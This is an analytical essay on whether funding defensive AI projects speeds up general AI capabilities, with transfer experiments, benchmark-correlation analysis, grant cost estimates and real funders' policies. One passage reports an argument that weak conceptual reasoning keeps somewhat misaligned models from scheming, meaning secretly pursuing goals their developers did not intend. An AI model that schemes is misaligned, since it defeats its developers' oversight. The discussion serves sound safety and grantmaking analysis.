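Another reader denied that the overlap was large. This reader argued that progress in capabilities depends on a few particular engineering skills, such as designing model architectures and scaling up the later stages of training. The reader thought that teaching models to judge philosophical arguments as well as a human philosopher was unlikely to produce an advance as important as the attention mechanism. The critic answered that inventing new architectures, or ways for models to keep learning, seems to require mainly the sort of open-ended reasoning used in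 philosophy.

The commenter also replied that when a computer can check the answers, a lab can let a model make an enormous number of attempts and reward the rare one that contains a clever idea. In philosophy nobody can reliably pick that attempt out of a billion, so a lab that wanted inventive AI researchers would do better to train on AI research itself. This argument works well for philosophy but less well for the hospital team's project, because software patches come with tests, and labs already train on software tasks with tests.

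Critics can also question whether companies have already found the easy improvements. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that markets approach efficiency only when competition is heavy and well-informed people work to make them efficient, and it applies this to machine learning. Hardly anyone used the idea behind Muon for nine years, which supports that view. A funder who agrees can consistently believe that defensive work is tractable and that it overlaps heavily with capabilities work, but must then accept that the project might find an easy general improvement.

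The only other way to avoid the contradiction is to accept that the defensive work may be intractable, which the critic was open to. If it is, the project would waste money and time but do no other harm.

Improving a skill can be a bad idea even if it overlaps little with overall capabilities. *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) is about the philosophy-like reasoning that people need when they can't run an experiment or write a proof. The post describes weakness at such reasoning as "almost orthogonal to overall capabilities," which concedes most of what the critic disputed. But it argues against improving the skill, on the grounds that this weakness is much of what stops somewhat misaligned models from scheming, or secretly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The people who proposed the work also consider scheming a more important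 downside than faster AI progress, but they expect the safety benefit to outweigh it. A low r shows only that a project would do little to speed up AI progress, and the same limit applies to any neglected skill that attackers could use.

### How far does training in one field carry over?

Experiments give no single value for r because it depends on the training method and the subject. In 2025 Tian Xie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model with 7 billion parameters on about 5,000 logic puzzles, in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. The model's score more than doubled on one mathematics competition, though from a low base, and rose by 38 percent on another. The critic cited this kind of result as evidence that the effects of narrow training can spread to other subjects.

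Maggie Huan and colleagues reached a less dramatic conclusion the same year, after testing more than 20 open-weight models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that had improved at mathematics did not improve much in other fields. The team then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone in two ways. Reinforcement learning also improved its performance in other fields, while supervised training on written solutions often made it worse in those fields. SWE-RL, Meta's experiment with software repairs, had shown much the same difference.

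The form of a defensive project's dataset therefore matters as well as its subject. If a developer uses written records of pump repairs for supervised training, the model will probably learn about pumps and not much else. Training it on the same repairs as tasks that a computer can score is more likely to improve its general reasoning.

In a 2025 study, the skills that benefited most from training in other fields were the general ones a cautious funder would least like to improve by accident. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues assembled 92,000 problems from six fields and used reinforcement learning to train models on different combinations. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science, which are common in pretraining data, even when the training problems came from other fields. They improved at logic puzzles, simulations and questions about tables mainly when they trained on those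 kinds of problems.

But a defensive project would probably add less at a frontier lab than these experiments suggest, because the lab's models have already had far more reinforcement learning than the small model Xie's team started with. A few thousand tasks about infusion pumps could still help a smaller developer that has done less of this training.

Skills also carry over from general training to specialized tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro apparently became much better at hacking mostly by learning to program well. If patching skill improves the same way, the next general model will bring much of the improvement that the hospital team is trying to pay for.

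### Do safety scores follow general capabilities?

An early attempt to measure this kind of dependence was *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues. The title refers to presenting ordinary gains in capabilities as progress in safety. Ren's team collected the scores of dozens of language models on tests of knowledge, mathematics and common sense. They put the tests on a common scale and used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted sum that best captured the differences between models:

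capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ.

Each z is a model's standardized score on one test, and each w is that test's weight. This single number accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the models' scores.

The team then ranked the models twice, by capabilities score and by their results on a safety test, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1)).

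Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. ρ ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite rankings. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capabilities and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, ρ is 0.8.

Several popular tests had correlations of about that size, including TruthfulQA (whether models repeat common misconceptions), ETHICS (moral judgments), and MT-Bench (the quality of answers in conversation). On other tests, more capable models tended to do worse. The correlation was roughly −0.5 for MACHIAVELLI, which measures how often AI players cause harm in text-based games. It was more strongly negative for WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computer systems.

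The result could depend on the measure used, even within a single topic. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also rewards correct answers, and it correlated strongly with capabilities. A measure of calibration error alone correlated with them only weakly. Ren's team recommended that researchers report such correlations and design safety tests whose scores do not automatically rise with general progress.

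For a funder, a high correlation is mainly evidence that the labs will raise the score without help, and much weaker evidence that raising the score would help the labs. Students who read well usually get better marks in history, but memorizing dates does not make anyone a better reader. Similarly, general programming ability could largely determine how models rank at patching pump software, even if training on pump manuals would not improve their programming. Measuring r requires an experiment like Huan's, in which researchers train models on one subject and test them on others.

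A low correlation doesn't guarantee that a project will add little to capabilities either. The test may be so noisy, or so easy or hard for every model, that the ranking is mostly chance. The correlation also describes only the models in the sample, and a project that invents a new training method could change the relationship.

Conceptual reasoning, the subject of later work, is a skill that tracks general capabilities, but not exactly. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests meant to help researchers improve this skill selectively. In the main test, models rate critiques of 560 short texts on subjects such as philosophy and AI risk, and their ratings are compared with those of human experts. Another test checks for contradictions, such as giving "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The third consists of 407 multiple-choice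 questions about decision theory.

Scores for the labs' most capable models have risen at a roughly steady rate since late 2024. But Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash did not lead their companies' models on this test, though they did on many others. Claude Opus 5 had the top score in August, 73.6. Cooper and colleagues put the practical maximum at about 91, because human experts don't fully agree on how good an argument is.

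They also roughly estimated that models would start to reach the limit of the argument test in about a year. If so, a project that improves performance on that test has about a year before general progress makes most of its contribution unnecessary. The project might stay useful for longer, because the underlying skill could keep improving after the test stops measuring it.

### Could the labs swamp the defensive effect too?

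Forethought, which favors funding protective AI applications, lists several ways a small investment can achieve nothing. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities, or may invest less once a donor enters the field. Automation could also make the work trivially easy to reproduce a few years later. And a tool built for one generation of models may be incompatible with the next, or no longer necessary, as happened when deep learning made earlier translation software obsolete.

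Suppose others spend $4 million a year on AI for patching hospital devices, so the $2 million grant raises the total by half. Under the proportional model with λ = 0.5, this dedicated work would go about 22 percent faster for a year. If it were the only source of progress, hospital patching would end the year about 2.7 months ahead of where it would have been without the grant.

If better general models account for 80 percent of the progress in hospital patching, the grant speeds up only the other 20 percent, and the lead falls to 16 days. If they account for 99 percent, the lead falls to 20 hours.

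| Progress in hospital patching that comes from general models | Lead in hospital patching | Lead in general capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 months | 10.5 minutes |
| 80% | 16 days | 10.5 minutes |
| 99% | 20 hours | 10.5 minutes |

The last column uses a targeting multiplier of 1 and the $50 billion estimate of research spending. Even in the bottom row, the grant does over a hundred times as much for hospital patching as for general capabilities. But few hospitals would pay $2 million to get better patching software 20 hours sooner. Showing that a grant has a negligible effect on capabilities is therefore not enough to justify it, because it may have hardly any effect on defense either.

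Forethought accepts that strong and lasting boosts are hard to achieve. It recommends choosing applications that the market has little reason to fund, and work that automation will speed up less because it depends on human input or on experiments limited by the speed of biological processes. A pathogen detection project, for example, needs a year to collect a year of weekly sewage samples, however good AI models become. A later project with better AI could analyze them more cheaply, but it could not collect samples from weeks that had already passed. The hospital team might similarly record how engineers diagnose and repair older devices, since much of that knowledge exists only in the engineers' memories.

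Such work is also unlikely to give labs a better way to train models, so the steps that protect a project from being swamped can reduce its effect on general capabilities. The two aims sometimes conflict, though. Forethought prefers curated datasets because they should outlast software built around a particular model, but if a dataset consists of tasks that a computer can score, its general value may last too. Changing the foundations that other developers build on can have even longer-lasting effects. Forethought warns that promoting a whole approach to AI might affect overall progress more than promoting a particular application.

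A lead can be valuable even if it soon disappears. The market might take a year or two to compensate for a donor's investment, and a tool could do important work in that time. Suppose hospitals use the team's tool to repair 100 flaws a month. With a 16-day lead, they will have repaired about 50 more flaws by any given date than they would have without the grant. Those repairs remain in place after a better general model makes the tool obsolete.

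The sixteen days matter little if criminals take another two years to get a comparable tool, because hospitals would have made the same repairs well before then. They matter far more if hospitals and attackers get access to the same powerful model in the same week. Forethought suggests aiming for benefits that arrive soon, since near-term needs are easier to predict. A grant that takes three years to produce a working tool would come too late for an attack expected next spring.

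A project can also spread its benefits by showing that an application is valuable, so that companies start to pay for it. The market then offsets less of the donor's money, but the same demonstration can draw new investment into AI. On balance, general capabilities could advance slightly more slowly, since the application might attract talented people who would otherwise have worked on more general systems. Forethought worries more about tools that automate research in one field than about peripheral applications, because the methods might help automate research in other fields. In such cases, it would weigh any acceleration against the benefit of having the application sooner.

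Better models alone will not get a patch onto a hospital's equipment. Given how few operators had adopted Theori's tool, a hospital team might achieve more by paying engineers to test patches on real pumps and persuading manufacturers to approve them. General progress in AI would make that work less valuable only if it also shortened testing and approval. The labs would learn almost nothing from the hospital team's work that they could use to train a model.

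## How can a funder judge a particular grant?

A funder can estimate how much sooner a grant would bring general capabilities, then weigh the harm of that speedup against the benefit of having the defense sooner. The estimate takes only simple arithmetic, but the inputs are very uncertain. The result of the weighing depends on how dangerous the funder thinks faster AI progress is, so two careful funders can make opposite decisions about the same grant.

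According to Forethought, a funder can judge a grant by its defensive benefit if the application is peripheral to AI progress, because its effect on when transformative AI arrives is probably tiny. If the application could spill over into AI research, the funder has to compare how much good it would do to have it earlier with how much better prepared the world would be if transformative AI arrived later because nobody had built it. The answer can change over time, because going without a useful application does more harm as AI applications come to determine more of what happens in the world.

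### Work that more people cannot speed up

In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI, criticized researchers who defended their work by saying it advanced alignment more than capabilities. He thought most such work did more harm than good, because some alignment research has to be done in sequence, so adding people cannot speed it up.

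He illustrated this with a simple model. Suppose aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that many people can work on at once. The other 100 come in four pieces that each take 25 years, no matter how many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. A project that brings AGI two years closer leaves only 24 years, which is too short for the 25-year pieces, even if the project completes the other 900 person-years of research.

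Soares thought that many people could share the work of observing how current models behave, but that finding the right concepts for thinking about minds was harder to do in parallel. In his view, a new generation of researchers may have to grow up with a flawed theory before anyone sees past it. He was therefore more tolerant of theoretical research that might advance capabilities, as long as the researchers did not publish large advances likely to bring AGI closer.

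One reader objected that building AGI might also involve sequential steps, in which case speeding up only the other steps would hardly bring AGI closer. Another noted that Soares's examples all came from mathematics and theoretical work, and that engineers can divide up their work much more easily, as rapid technological progress in wartime suggests. A defender of Soares answered that nobody yet knew how to align an AGI even in principle, so the problem was not ready for engineers. A third reader thought researchers might not need a complete theory in time, because methods that work on today's systems could let those systems help align the next ones.

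Another reader asked for numbers, since almost everything people do has some effect on when AGI arrives. Soares's example involves a loss of two years, whereas a $2 million grant might lose minutes or hours. In his model, a lost day is fatal only if the sequential work would otherwise have finished with less than a day to spare. If AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in a 20-year period that includes the finishing date, the chance of this is about 1 in 7,300. For a lost hour, the chance is one twenty-fourth of that. On this argument, losing time is very harmful, but the harm is proportional to the time lost.

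Some defensive work, such as collecting weekly sewage samples, also has to be done in sequence, which can count in a grant's favor. A grant that starts the collection a year earlier gains a year of the kind of time Soares wants to protect.

Researchers also disagree about whether to weigh costs against benefits case by case. In an exchange with another safety researcher, Christiano suggested valuing a project at

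safety progress − X × acceleration,

where X is the amount of safety progress that would make up for one unit of acceleration. A project with ten units of safety progress and one of acceleration is then better than a project with one and zero, as long as X is below 9. The other researcher agreed that the balance is what ultimately matters, but wanted safety researchers to aim for as little effect on general capabilities as possible. People under competitive pressure, this researcher argued, are prone to motivated reasoning about the balance. A funder can keep Christiano's formula and reduce this bias by having somebody other than the applicant choose X and estimate the acceleration.

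### Three grants of $2 million

Suppose a funder has three proposals, each for $2 million over one year. The first team would install existing patching tools in hospitals and test the patches on real equipment. The second would publish a large environment for training models to find software flaws, with thousands of flawed programs and automatic scoring. The third would develop a new general training method, which it hopes will make defensive agents more reliable.

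Each estimate below is the sum of three terms: the project's share of research spending, adjusted by the targeting multiplier; the effect of a widely adopted technique, weighted by its probability; and any effect on what labs work on. The estimates assume that the world's research spending is $50 billion and that returns don't diminish (λ = 1). The other inputs are illustrative guesses.

| | Hospital installation | Training environment | Training method |
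|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting multiplier for routine work | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Time saved through budget share | 2 minutes | 21 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Chance of a widely adopted technique | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Time saved if labs adopt it | 10 days | 10 days | 30 days |
| Average time saved through adoption | 9 seconds | 14 minutes | 7.2 hours |
| Average time saved by changing lab priorities | None | 53 minutes | Included in adoption |
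| Total | About 2 minutes | About 1.5 hours | About 7.5 hours |
| Who gains most from publication | Hospitals | Smaller developers and people who use their models | Labs with the most computing power |
| Input that matters most | Targeting multiplier | Chance that labs train for it | Chance of a widely adopted technique |

The hospital installation has the smallest effect under almost any reasonable assumptions. Most of the money would pay for visits, testing and staff training, none of which helps a lab train a model. Even if the multiplier were 1 instead of 0.1, the total would be only about 21 minutes. Publishing the patches has a separate risk, because they reveal flaws that attackers could exploit before every hospital installs the patches.

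The estimate for the training environment depends mainly on whether labs adopt it as a target. In the table, the environment has a 2 percent chance of having as much influence as SWE-bench, for which the guess was 1.8 days. If that chance were 20 percent, the environment's total would be more than nine hours, which is higher than the training method's.

But hacking skills are a bigger worry for this grant than general capabilities. Open-weight models lag by roughly six months in these skills. If the environment closed 5 percent of that gap, anyone could download a model with a given level of hacking skill nine days sooner, which is almost 150 times the environment's effect on general capabilities. Earlier access would help both criminals and the volunteers who maintain software, so the funder has to estimate which group would use it first.

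The estimate for the training method depends almost entirely on the chance of success. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, the total falls from 7.5 hours to about one hour, and if it is 1 in 10, the total rises to three days. The 7.5 hours is also an average of very uneven outcomes. In 99 cases out of 100, the world loses about 21 minutes because of the grant, and in the remaining case it loses a month.

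To decide whether these losses are acceptable, the funder needs a common unit, such as expected lives. Suppose another year of preparation would lower the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, each lost minute would then mean about 15 more expected deaths. In the 20-year version of Soares's model, a year of preparation lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, so each lost minute means about 760 more expected deaths.

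| Grant | Lives it must save if a year lowers the risk by 0.1 points | Lives it must save if a year lowers the risk by 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital installation | 34 | 1,700 |
| Training environment | 1,340 | 67,000 |
| Training method | 6,900 | 345,000 |

With the lower figure, the hospital grant could plausibly pass, since a single large attack can disrupt care for many thousands of patients. With the higher figure, losing even two minutes does more harm than the grant does good, unless the grant prevents a disaster. A funder who takes extinction risk that seriously therefore cannot approve a grant just because it speeds up AI only slightly, and would probably look for projects that lower the same risk directly, where the benefit could be as large as the harm. People who think faster AI progress would save lives on balance, for example by speeding up medical research, would count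 the lost minutes as a gain.

### What real funders ask

Several funders judge a project's effect on capabilities by what it would do as well as by its budget. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund does this most directly. Its *Our grantmaking process* says the fund tries to screen out grants with a high chance of serious harm and is particularly concerned about work that could significantly speed up AI progress. Fund managers score each application from −5 to +5, and the fund approves those whose average exceeds a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. Averaging could weaken the screen. If four managers gave a project +5 and one gave it −5 because of its side effects, its average would be 3, which would pass a threshold of 2.5.

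In November 2023, Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered grants of $300,000 to $3 million for benchmarks that test how well AI agents do consequential real-world tasks. It eventually awarded $25 million. In its call for proposals, it acknowledged that such benchmarks might accelerate dangerous AI, but concluded that the benefits outweighed the risk. It excluded proposals whose main aim was to build better agents, but allowed teams to improve agents incidentally while testing them.

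Cotra, who oversaw the call, first surveyed 47 senior people working on existential risks from AI. She wanted to avoid the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one of several people can start a project alone and the most optimistic goes ahead, even if most of the others think it harmful. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative and four had no idea, though 11 had felt torn at first. Soares, one of the four, worried that the tests might give a false sense of security and doubted that anyone had a workable plan for responding to alarming results.

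Despite the exclusion of agent-building, *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* objected to two of the awards because the professors leading them also developed AI agents. One award gave Princeton $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan, a co-author of SWE-bench. The other gave Carnegie Mellon $547,452 for a project led by Graham Neubig, who had co-founded a company that builds an open-source coding agent.

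A commenter replied that paying people for useful work can be good even if they also do harmful work, especially when the funder can easily check the result, as with a benchmark. The commenter acknowledged that developers might speed up their research by aiming for the new tests. But the commenter thought developers would probably have found comparably good targets anyway, while the public might learn things from the tests that it would not otherwise know. SWE-bench's history makes this argument less convincing, because good tests of realistic coding were scarce when it appeared.

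Coefficient Giving's later preferences would reduce some side effects. Its 2025 *Capability evaluations are not on track* favored tests of specific dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, over tests of the general skills that lead to them, such as ordinary programming. The stated reason was that these tests measure risk more accurately. The same call also sought tests of AI research, and a lab that trained its models to do well on those could speed up AI much more than one that trained them to patch hospital software.

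Some funders exclude whole types of work. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a $20 million program run with Open Philanthropy, excluded projects that make AI safer mainly by "improving standard system performance metrics unrelated to safety." One reader took this to exclude any research with large side effects on capabilities. Another pointed out that the wording is narrower, and that a project could qualify even if its insights helped capabilities more than safety. The program also excluded research on protecting AI systems from attackers, so many defensive projects could not apply.

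The scope rules for the British government's Systemic Safety Grants would separate the hospital installation from the training method. *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, a guide for applicants, listed a project to make a model's statements more accurate as out of scope and a project to help people trust legitimate content despite unreliable AI as in scope. Changing the systems around AI is unlikely to give labs a better way to train it. But the guide also invited proposals for AI tools that detect attacks, and a team could build one by training a model on hacking exercises.

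The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation among people and AI systems, compares the skills a project would improve. Understanding other agents can help an AI system cooperate with or deceive them. The foundation wants progress on skills that reliably benefit society to outpace progress on skills that could also do harm. This is the closest of these policies to differential technological development, and it applies to both specialized and general capabilities.

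Funders also commonly ask whether the work would happen without their grant. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025) says the foundation is unlikely to fund research aimed at commercially valuable results, because such work can usually attract other money. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call the foundation issued with Google DeepMind and others, asks whether a market failure makes companies unlikely to solve the problem. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page asks for research that "would not otherwise occur."

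These questions probably screen out some projects that labs would want to copy, but they can also favor the riskiest ones. A training method that nobody else would find for years easily passes the replaceability test. For the same reason, it could bring capabilities forward by much more than a method that a rival is about to publish.

The five criteria in the Foresight Institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) do not include a separate question about capabilities. The institute awards about $5 million a year for work that includes computer security, and encourages speculative projects with large potential benefits. It also funds open-source tools that automate scientific research, including generating hypotheses and designing experiments. Automated research is the kind of application that Forethought thinks might spill over into AI progress, so these grants need the full comparison even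 though most are a few hundred thousand dollars or less.

### Conditions a funder can attach

A funder can limit the part of a proposal that causes concern instead of approving the proposal as written or rejecting it. In Cotra's survey, Habryka leaned in favor of the benchmark program but thought it would be bad to pay for a $5 million run training a frontier language model on many games. He was more comfortable with small additional training runs costing less than $1 million. A limit like this is more informative than the total size of the grant because it concerns what the money buys.

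Many funders already pay in stages, though mainly to make sure that teams deliver. The AI Security Institute pays monthly in arrears, after teams report on their milestones. The Foresight Institute may divide large grants into installments. Schmidt Sciences, which manages the 2026 call on groups of AI agents, funds multi-year projects through one-year awards that depend on progress. A funder could use the same arrangement to check for side effects.

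For the training method, the funder might first pay $300,000 for experiments on small models. The team would train one model with the new method and another with a standard method, then compare them on defensive tasks and on unrelated ones, such as mathematics. If the new method improved scores on the unrelated tasks by more than an agreed amount, outside reviewers would decide what the team could publish before it received the next payment. If this check identified half of the techniques that labs would otherwise adopt, and the team kept those private, the estimate would fall from about 7.5 hours to about four. The check would miss methods that are generally useful only in large models.

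Delaying publication can help even if the team eventually publishes everything. If labs would discover the method themselves in 90 days, publishing it after 60 days gives it to them only 30 days sooner. Defenders outside the team would also have to wait, unless the team shares the method with them privately. The funder has to agree on the delay with the team before work starts, because researchers who need publications for their careers have little reason to accept one later.

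The best condition for the training environment is probably restricted access. The team could give the environment first to software maintainers and trusted security companies, and leave out exercises that reward a model for turning a flaw into a working attack. *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, a set of slides for applicants to Open Philanthropy's 2023 program, mentions withholding a benchmark as one way to limit the risk. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call asks teams that publish benchmarks to keep representative test sets private, mainly so that models can't learn the answers, but developers could still train on the published part.

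Confidentiality is often negotiable. The Foresight Institute prefers teams to share their results openly but makes exceptions for projects that require secrecy. The hospital team might need such an exception for only a few months, while manufacturers install the fixes. Its funder could make the final payment depend on how many devices have received a tested patch, which would discourage the team from spending the money on a more impressive model.

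Outside reviewers need enough technical knowledge to recognize a generally useful method, and enough independence to oppose the grant. The Foresight Institute sends applications to at least three technical advisers, and the Cooperative AI Foundation uses external reviewers before making a final decision. Cotra surveyed far more people, but one critic thought an independent party should have run the survey. Cotra had chosen the respondents, told them she wanted to launch the program, and collected their names. She also worked for a funder with great influence over their field. A funder that wants honest objections could let an outside organization choose the reviewers and pass on their comments anonymously.
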